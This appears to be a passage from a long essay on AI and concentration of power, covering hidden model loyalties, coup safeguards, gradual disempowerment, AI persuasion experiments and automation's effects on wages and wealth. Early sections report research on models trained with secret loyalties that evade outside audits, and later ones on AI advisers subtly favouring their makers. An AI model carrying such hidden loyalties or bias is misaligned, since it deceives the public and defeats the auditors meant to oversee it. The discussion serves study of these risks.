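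Evidence on hidden loyalties comes from much smaller models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three open-weight models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. The loyalty appeared only in certain kinds of conversation, and in about 70% of those. Auditors who questioned the models from outside never found it unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then no technique worked in more than 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked better and identified examples that had created the loyalty.

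These models favoured the politician in a narrow set of conversations and didn't plan anything. A loyalty useful in a coup would have to guide an AI's decisions in situations nobody had foreseen, and stay hidden through years of testing and use. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outside questioning isn't enough to detect a hidden loyalty, but weak evidence that anyone could hide the kind Forethought fears.

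### What would stand in the way?

Armies buy weapons slowly because each new system has to go through design, testing, budgeting and training. Generals also have reason to distrust a machine that might obey someone else. This gives governments time to change the command structure before automated units become numerous. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious but thinks competition or the threat of war could rush them. Slow procurement offers little protection against a group that erodes the government from within, since a ministry can adopt new software much faster than an army can replace its infantry.

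Rival AI systems could also help to defend a government. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on an earlier simulated attack, and about four months on another measure. The AI Security Institute had found a lag of six to ten months in 2025, but warns that the narrower gap may not last after recent jumps in closed models' abilities. If several developers remain close in ability, a government can use one company's AI to check another's. This works well against a hidden loyalty that only one company has introduced, but doesn't help if every supplier openly trains its AI to obey the same president.

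Some governments already divide their armed forces so that no single commander can easily take over, a practice researchers call counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies the idea to computer systems, but says it works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Ten robot units under ten commanders provide little protection if they all run the same model and one person can update it.

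It is unclear whether hidden loyalties will become easier or harder to detect. Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. They can test a model in far more situations than they could test a human spy, and can examine its internal workings and training data. Forethought accepts that these methods may improve, but worries that auditors may not get enough access, or may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

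Seizing the capital wouldn't guarantee control of the country. Kapp held Berlin but couldn't govern Germany. In 2025 an attempted coup in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened, according to ADF Magazine. A usurper in the United States would also face 50 state governments with their own police. Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, but AI would then have to run power stations, hospitals, ports and tax offices, which requires far more automation than a few robot battalions. AI might be able to help someone seize power well before it could replace the people whose cooperation a new ruler needs, and a coup during that period could fail the way Kapp's did.

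### Safeguards and the steps they would block

Forethought's proposed safeguards each block a different part of the process.

| Safeguard | Step it would block | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Open loyalty to one leader | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
| Divide command of automated forces | One person ordering enough force to take over | Allies of that person may hold the other commands |
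| Audit models, training data and code independently | Hidden loyalties | Auditors need deep access and capable AI |
| Use several independent AI suppliers | One hidden loyalty spreading through the whole army | No help if every system obeys the same leader |
| Secure critical systems before releasing strong hacking AI | Hacking of automated forces | Finding a flaw to repair it also shows how to exploit it |
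| Have several public bodies oversee weapons research | Secret construction of a private force | Civilian factories may be able to switch to weapons |
| Share access to the strongest AI | A small group keeping it for itself | Some abilities would also help terrorists or hostile states |
| Ban partisan use of government AI | Erosion from within | Selective enforcement can look lawful |

A rule that AI must obey the law would be hard to apply, because coups often happen when different authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI could leave such disputes to a court, but if every automated soldier obeyed every court order, the judges could stage a coup themselves. Human armies would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and legislature. Forethought suggests testing AI on a huge range of strange and controversial cases before deployment, and more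 tentatively proposes a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens.

Forethought recommends giving auditors and several branches of government, rather than the public, access to dangerous AI abilities. The US government already influences which organisations can use some new models. Such restrictions may keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they would increase the risk of a coup if a few senior officials kept the best systems for themselves. Merging all advanced AI development into one national project could improve security and reduce racing between companies, but it has a similar drawback, because no independent developer would then have AI good enough to check the project's work.

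A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these protections. Forethought thinks they would still help, because changing some of them requires other people's agreement. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI supplier by itself. Many leaders might also never attempt a coup unless they had an easy opportunity.

Contracts are a weaker protection against a president whose officials can threaten the supplier, as Anthropic discovered in June when the government forced it to withdraw two models. Safeguards that the executive branch doesn't run are more useful against an elected leader. Forethought recommends giving the legislature its own technical staff and sharing information about the most advanced systems with members of all major parties, who have the strongest reason to object if government AI begins working for one party.

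## Could most people lose political influence without a seizure of power?

People could lose most of their political influence while elections take place on time and nobody breaks the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a substantial risk of this even if AI improves slowly and never tries to take power. In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence as institutions stop needing their work and consent.

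Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, and they give two reasons. One is that people deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that the institutions can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and avoid provoking them too far. They think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

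AI that replaced human workers would weaken this pressure. A state could tax the output of AI instead of its citizens' wages. It could use AI to detect protests and stop them before they grew, and it would need fewer police and soldiers who might refuse an order. Replacing officials and judges would remove the judgement they use when they apply the law, and AI might draft laws so complicated that citizens couldn't use them without AI. Companies would also produce less for most households, which depend on wages and could afford less without them.

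A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an erratic personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later make other companies' models behave like it. The example is weak because people did most of the spreading and little harm came of it.

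When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it faster in others. A company that replaces its workers has more money for lobbying, and can use it to defeat rules that would protect workers elsewhere. Attempts to fix the problem can also make it worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for money, when it used to depend on them. All this could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and states that keep people in charge to their own disadvantage may lose to those that don't.

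Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end with all of humanity powerless, and perhaps extinct. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, finds this unconvincing if AI does what its owners want. Income from AI would then go to the people who own it. The few dozen people running the leading states and companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and strong reasons to avoid competing in ways that would leave them powerless. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power in this way is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

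This is a good objection to the claim about all of humanity, but most people could still lose political influence. Even according to the notes, a state that no longer needed its citizens' work might stop serving them, leaving power with capital owners, executives and officials.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to life in countries that depend on oil or minerals. Such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government with oil money gains little from schools, courts or healthy workers beyond what it needs to extract and export the oil. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that depend on AI profits to lose interest in people for the same reason. They think the effect would be stronger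 than with oil, because oil fields still need some workers and eventually run dry, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

Oil money doesn't always have the same effect, though. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

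Some researchers had predicted that rulers would buy loyalty with generous welfare, and others that they would neglect the population and enrich themselves. Eibl and Hertog think rulers neglect people by default but pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. If so, AI that made revolts hopeless would remove the fear that made Oman's rulers generous. Oman is also an exception only in living standards, since its people became healthier without gaining the power to remove their ruler.

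Norway is an exception in political influence as well. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. According to Drago and Laine, a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggested a less comforting explanation, that Norway depends less on oil. She estimated that oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If AI eventually provided nearly all government revenue, even Norway's institutions might not cope.

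However, dependence on resource revenue can't be the whole explanation. By Drago and Laine's figures, the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, much the same share as Norway gets from oil, but nearly three-quarters of its people live in extreme poverty. A high share could also be a result of bad government as much as a cause, because a badly governed country may have little to tax except oil.

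Some of the damage may not depend on whether rulers need their people. *Power Fragmentation and the Resource Curse* finds that governments give away more in tax breaks, and collect less tax overall, when the minister of mines comes from the same place or ethnic group as the country's leader. An AI industry with friends in government might get similar favours, but that would be ordinary favouritism, which voters and finance ministers already know how to fight.

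The evidence from oil states is a serious warning for autocracies and weak democracies, but mildly reassuring for strong democracies. It can't settle what would happen under near-complete automation, because Norwegians kept their jobs throughout the oil boom and their government still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

### Elections that decide less

Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In the oligarchy she imagined for 80,000 Hours, elections continue, but political parties use AI from big technology companies to help choose candidates, and the AI favours people those companies like. Voters without jobs then pick whichever candidate promises the largest payments.

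Wealth would help keep such a system in place. Anyone who owned even a modest amount of capital might become rich enough not to object, and the biggest winners could buy off the rest of the elite. Rich people could also pay to run millions of copies of the best AI to work out what was happening and what to do next, whereas today they have to hire analysts, who work at human speed.

Everyone else might struggle to see that power was shifting. Hadshar lists several possible causes: companies and governments may hide what their AI can do, events may move too fast for people to follow, and AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intends it. In a scenario she invented, two AI companies want to merge, and citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it. The advisers, built by the same two companies, argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

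Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people would be so easily misled. She cited research from a few years ago which found that most people still got their news from mainstream outlets and were harder to persuade of falsehoods than many had feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly need AI to keep up with the news. She agreed that blatantly biased AI would drive users away, so she worries more about bias mild enough for users to tolerate. She is also more concerned about journalists and judges, whose work is to check the powerful, than about the average voter. Hadshar calls this part of her account speculative and thinks AI could equally make people better informed.

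### How persuasive is AI?

AI can already change people's minds more effectively than skilled humans, at least in writing and for a while. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

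| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Any improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

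The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive whether or not the claims were true. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

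The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and the researchers didn't tell them whether that stranger was human. Most voters would ignore such an invitation, and a shift of a few points on a scale of agreement doesn't necessarily change a vote. A single campaign using AI like this probably couldn't control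 an election.

The company behind an assistant that people consult every day has a much better opportunity to persuade them, because it can reach the same person repeatedly. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to AI wouldn't remove the supplier's advantage, since the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for.

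### Would voters still be able to protect themselves?

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, license AI-run companies according to their record, or require developers to train models in different ways so that they don't all share the same goals. Voters would still have these powers legally after automation, but the powers depend on someone carrying out the voters' decisions. A government that cancelled an election today would risk strikes and disobedient soldiers, and Hadshar thinks neither would matter much if AI did nearly all the work and ran the army. The right to vote would then depend on safeguards that stop AI from obeying a leader over the law.

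Qureshi argued that pensioners seem to keep their influence without working, and suggested that rich democracies have come to value everyone's right to a say. Hadshar answered that only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and that values might change quickly once AI produced much of what people read. The example is also limited because pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to retire one day, under governments that need those workers. It is good evidence that a large minority can keep its influence without economic power, but not that a whole population could.

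AI might also help citizens to organise. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes AI agents that could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for grassroots groups, though richer people might have better agents. Citizens could also use AI to read every government contract and compare officials' promises with their votes. They could still use AI in these ways after full automation, because none of them depends on the value of human work. But monitoring makes voting more useful without replacing it, because exposing an official achieves little unless courts or voters can still remove him.

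Competing AI advisers could check one another if their suppliers were truly independent. In Hadshar's merger scenario, an adviser from a third company might have given citizens a different answer. But the honest adviser might not win, since Hackenburg's participants were bad at spotting false claims. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a hypothetical market in which some companies sell truthful AI, their rivals deny that it is any more truthful, and most people choose AI that tells them what they want to hear. Competition between advisers would still be possible under nearly complete automation, but it would be harder to maintain if a few companies owned most of the hardware.

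### Why slow progress could be enough

None of this requires AI that far exceeds the best humans. In an earlier essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago expects the curse to begin when there is widely available AI that is better, cheaper, faster and more reliable than people at most economic activity, which is roughly AGI. An AI that replaces an official only has to do the same job at a lower cost, and many such replacements could add up over decades without any sudden jump. Hadshar thinks control of information might even matter more if progress is slow, because influence over what people believe takes time to build.

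Slow progress also gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, a society that saw it was losing influence would argue, organise and fight over it, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrived. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, supports part of this by noting that citizens have views about the pace and terms of automation as well as compensation for lost jobs.

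Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they think a country that restricted AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't. Resistance would work best early, while strikes are still disruptive and governments still need income tax. Hadshar thinks workers might even gain bargaining power for a time if AI took over office work but people were still needed for physical work. Workers could use that period to strengthen their institutions.

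Drago and Laine propose watching how much government revenue comes from taxes on all company profits. They would take a rise towards the levels of resource-dependent states as a sign that the curse had begun. In 2022, that share averaged 11.5% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway, a democracy, is already at about 30%, so the measure can show that a government needs its people less without showing that it has stopped listening to them.

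## What would it do to wages and the ownership of wealth?

AI could reduce workers' share of national income even as their wages rose. But if AI could do everything a worker does, no employer would pay a person more than the AI would cost, and most income would go to the owners of AI and hardware. Economists disagree about how close an economy would come to that point and whether wages would fall below today's level on the way.

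### A smaller share can come with higher wages

Economists often describe how capital and labour combine with the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function:

Y = A[aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software and AI) and L is labour. A is overall productivity, and a is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace labour. In an example from the economist Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, so σ is 2.

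Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while nothing else changes. If K, L and A all start at 1, a is 0.4. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the inner exponent is a half, so output grows from 1 to (0.4 × 10 + 0.6)², or about 21. In a competitive market, labour's share of income falls to 0.6/4.6, or 13%, but total wages rise from 0.6 to about 2.8, which is 4.6 times their starting level.

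With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, and output grows only to 1/(0.004 + 0.6), or 1.7. Labour's share rises to 99%.

| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Total capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | Falls by 97% | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21 times | 4.6 times | 46 times | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 41 times | No change | 100 times | 1.5% |

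Workers are better off with 13% of a large economy than with 99% of a small one, so their wages can rise even as their share of income falls. But the falling share does widen the gap between workers and owners. When the elasticity is 2, owners' income grows ten times as much as wages.

Most estimates from past data put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this result very robust for the United States. But the machines in those studies needed people to run them, so the estimates don't show what would happen with AI that runs itself.

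Wages don't fall in any row of the table, because the example only adds more capital of the same kind. Automation also changes which jobs machines can do, which can lower wages.

### The cost of the AI substitute

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and can write ten legal memos in that hour. Each memo costs 30 cents, so a lawyer who needs an hour to write an equally good one can't charge more than 30 cents for it. If demand for chips pushed the rent up to $30, the lawyer could charge up to $3. The limit on wages is therefore higher when compute is scarce, and it falls as compute gets cheaper or AI gets more efficient.

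Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. He defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work, including physical work, with enough compute, and assumes that compute grows without limit. AI then takes over all "bottleneck" work, meaning work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy and food. Each person's wage settles at or below the cost of the compute needed to reproduce their most demanding work. Wages stay above zero because compute always has other valuable uses, but they stop growing while output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

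The model doesn't predict how soon this would happen. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. By those figures, the world's computers match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and matching eight billion people would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power. However, AI seems to need far less computation than a brain for much of its work, as Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million AI researchers for OpenAI alone implies. AI could therefore hold down wages long before computers matched the world's brains.

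### Could wages fall below today's?

Restrepo thinks workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AGI. The move couldn't raise total output if the economy already used everyone as productively as possible. So these workers must already have been earning at least what they would produce in the zone, which is their old wage.

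Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They divide work into small tasks that machines become able to do one by one, in order of how much computing each requires. At first automation raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do while machines make everything else plentiful. But as those tasks run out, too many people compete to do them.

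In one example, an economy has ten times as much capital as labour, measured by what each can do. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or 91%. This matches capital's share of everything available to do the work. At that point a worker is worth no more than an equally productive machine, even though only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks.

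These results are compatible because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are the same under full automation as with no automation, so the 85% fall only returns them to that level. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose that benefit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise the same objection in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, and add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

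Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, each starting with machines doing 61% of tasks.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
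| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the paper's starting values, wages in the two AGI scenarios end up about 64% below where they began, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. In the last scenario, wages recover because capital keeps accumulating. Once there are enough machines, people become scarce again in the tasks that only they can do. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation. The simulations hold general productivity constant. If AI also sped up invention, wages in the model could rise again even after full automation, because each worker and machine would produce more.

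Limited supplies of land, minerals and energy could make the outcome worse for wages. Korinek and Suh repeat the business-as-usual scenario with a resource in fixed supply that accounts for 10% of the economy. In this version, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though some tasks always remain for people. The fixed resource makes further investment less and less worthwhile, so investment can't keep up with automation.

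This also breaks Restrepo's argument, because a zone without AI would compete with data centres and robot factories for land and electricity. Even if a worker's pay stayed the same, food and rent might cost more. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and other resources, and that the total of wages and land rents would still rise. That rise would benefit landowners but could leave tenants worse off.

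Compute is different because people can make more of it. Korinek and Suh expect it to earn very high returns while it is scarce, and ordinary returns once owners have built enough. Demand has kept up with supply so far. In a conversation with two economists in June 2026, Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier.

The fall in wages might be gradual or sudden. In Restrepo's model, if a shortage of compute limits automation, workers have time to move between tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and slow progress in AI research is the limit, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay, while those whose work AI can't yet do may earn much more for a time. Thompson and colleagues think compute may be the tighter limit. Improvements in ordinary processors slowed from 52% a year around 2000 to 4%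 by 2018, and automating a task can be technically possible long before it is worth the money.

Even gradual automation can hurt workers. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, pointed out in the conversation with Patel that automation replaced telephone operators over about 20 years. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Governments responded quickly to sudden unemployment during the pandemic, but Imas worries that a slow decline in pay would never look like an emergency.

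### Would wealth gaps compound?

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when labour and capital need each other, a growing stock of capital lowers the return on each unit and raises wages. They compare owners of capital to people who own the only oases in a desert. If the owners all keep digging new oases until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less than before. The first row of the table above shows the same effect, with owners losing 97% of their income.

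Trammell and Patel think AI would make Piketty right about the future. If robots can do all the work, each one stays useful however many there are, and investment no longer shifts income towards workers. Differences in saving then make wealth more and more unequal. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and both earn a 20% annual return on it, but one saves 90% of its income and the other 50%. Their wealth grows at 18% and 10% a year. The first family is about eight times as rich as the second after 30 years, and 67 times as rich after 60.

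Today the children of a family that has spent its capital can get jobs and start again, but without wages the family could never recover. New entrepreneurs would also stop displacing old fortunes if AI did their work. The rich can also invest in private companies that most people can't buy shares in. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have caught up by combining foreign machines with cheap labour.

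Trammell and Patel estimate the effect on inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of investments, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Because ownership of shares is much more concentrated than ownership of houses, they think something like 0.95 is possible even before differences in saving have any effect. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

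Albrecht mainly criticises Trammell and Patel for jumping to an extreme case. Labour's share reaches zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if investment stays worthwhile however much capital already exists. Savers want perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting, and they must also recover what their machines lose in value. The rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's chips obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year, compared with 5–10% for traditional equipment. Chips would therefore have to earn 33–35% a year to attract new investment, and traditional equipment 8–15%. If returns fell below those levels, capital would stop growing, perhaps with labour still receiving 30% or 40% of income.

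This is a good objection to the claim that nearly everything would end up with the heirs of today's richest investors. If labour kept 30% of income, people without capital would still have something to save. But Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, perhaps to 70%, which would widen inequality a great deal. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel explained that by full automation they mean machines *could* produce everything, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Under this definition, people might still work, and even earn high wages.

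In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated and false assumptions. One assumption in this case is that people will keep owning the capital. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay thought AI systems were more likely to end up owning it, because they would know much more than human investors about which new assets mattered. The human share could then fall to roughly zero, which would be closer to AI takeover than to inequality between people, since the distribution among humans would hardly matter.

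The economy is not yet close to meeting the argument's conditions. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell said that about half of what Americans pay for computers and electronics still goes to labour somewhere in the supply chain.

### Comparative advantage and human jobs

The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can specialize in what it gives up least to produce. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a version of this argument in which AI surpasses people as much as people surpass ants. Even then, AI might gain by trading with people, because that would free its time for more valuable work.

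Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect people to have some work, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. The lawyer might have a comparative advantage in writing memos because the chip could do something more valuable, but the chip's rent of $3 an hour already includes the value of its other uses, so the lawyer still gets 30 cents. Restrepo adds that AI wouldn't leave essential work entirely to people, because a growing economy would need more of it than they could supply.

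Krugman explains that Ricardo eventually realised technology can lower wages even while it raises GDP, if it reduces demand for labour and increases demand for capital. Imas drew a different lesson from Ricardo's pessimism, noting that machines did take over much of the work of Ricardo's time, but goods became cheaper, people spent the savings on services, and employment in the United States is now close to its highest level ever. A prediction of permanent unemployment can therefore fail, but the new jobs went to people because machines couldn't do them.

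Some work might remain because customers want a person to do it. In an experiment Imas described, people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, one popular artist couldn't serve the whole market, and the work might be spread among many people. The human part of a job could also be small, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis that AI had made.

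Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if AI were sufficiently better. They might not insist on a human therapist if an AI as good as the world's best were available at any hour. He expects some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and live performance, to stay human, but only because wages there would be too low to make automation worthwhile. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of compute replaces an athlete, because people pay to watch the human struggle. The cost of AI does not limit pay for work like that.

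How much this would help workers depends on how much everyone else spends on things that only humans can provide. If people spent a fifth of their income on such things, about a fifth of all income would go to the people who provided them. Trammell predicts that the share would become very small. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past who expects people to tire of yoghurt, yurts and horses as they get richer, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. He accepts that the share could grow if people tired of automated goods faster than companies invented new ones. Imas stresses that nobody has collected good data on how much extra people would pay to keep a human involved in each job.

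Bottlenecks would protect workers better than sentiment. If people remained essential even to a few kinds of production, and machines made everything else abundant, wages could rise enormously, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share might then increase. But the protection lasts only as long as AI can't do the work, and high wages give companies a strong reason to keep trying to automate it. Korinek and Suh also show that if workers differ in the hardest task they can do, the benefits might go to a shrinking group at the top, who earn more and more while everyone else competes with machines.

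A society could reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges and priests as examples. They also calculate what happens if a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their baseline scenario, the government would have to intervene after about 14 years, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have had. Competition from countries that didn't slow automation would make the policy hard to sustain.

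### Abundance despite inequality

Competition between AI companies would pass much of the benefit on to their customers. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who could move goods more cheaply, rather than the railways' owners. If several companies sold similar AI, or anyone could run a good open-weight model, no company could charge much more than its costs. Lower prices would help everyone who had money to spend, but wouldn't give an income to people who had lost theirs. Owners of chips, land and robots would also still earn the ordinary return on them, despite competition among sellers of AI.

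*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there could be enough material abundance for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. Poor people can get richer even while inequality grows. If output grew a hundredfold and the poorest half's share fell from 20% to 1%, that half would still have five times as much as before. Growth at Korinek and Suh's steady rate of 18% a year would multiply output by 27 in 20 years, and a 5% tax on that output would raise more than the whole economy produces today.

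Growth on that scale would make mass poverty a political choice, because a tiny part of the gains would be enough to prevent it. It would do less to help people get things that can't become abundant, such as a particular beach or influence over a government. Someone with five times today's income could still lose every auction and every lobbying contest to people with a thousand times as much.

The danger of poverty is greater if AI replaces many workers without producing much growth. If AI did programmers' work for only slightly less than their salaries, companies would have a reason to dismiss them, but there would be little extra wealth to compensate them with. Trammell thinks this is possible, but AI would have to be only barely good enough to replace them. Patel pointed out that even a government with the money might find it hard to justify paying a dismissed programmer $200,000 a year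 when many people still working earned much less.

### Taxes, public ownership and shares

Trammell and Patel think a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality of wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extreme. The tax would reduce growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on saving. Capital could also move abroad more easily when it no longer needed skilled workers nearby, and high returns would speed up the shift. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after around a decade with returns of 5% a year, or in less than a year with returns of 100%. A country that refused to join the tax agreement might grow so quickly that the others couldn't punish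 it.

Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers as long as their wages depended on capital. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, if the tax made capital grow 50-fold instead of 100-fold, wages would rise 3.4-fold instead of 4.6-fold. Giving workers about 7% of the remaining capital income would make up the difference, though this ignores the cost of replacing old machines, which would reduce what the government could tax. The objection is therefore strong if the government keeps or wastes the revenue, but much weaker if workers receive it.

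A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but Trammell and Patel think ownership would still become completely concentrated in the long run. Land can't be moved abroad to avoid tax, but land and other natural resources provide only about 5% of income, which limits what a tax on them could raise. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend.

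Public ownership would give people an income from capital directly. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. If a public fund owned 20% of all capital in the example with an elasticity of 2, it would receive 17% of national income, which is more than all wages combined. Trammell and Patel mention a further step, in which the state would own all capital and competing AI managers would run the companies. This would avoid the problem of private fortunes but make everyone's income depend on whoever controlled the state.

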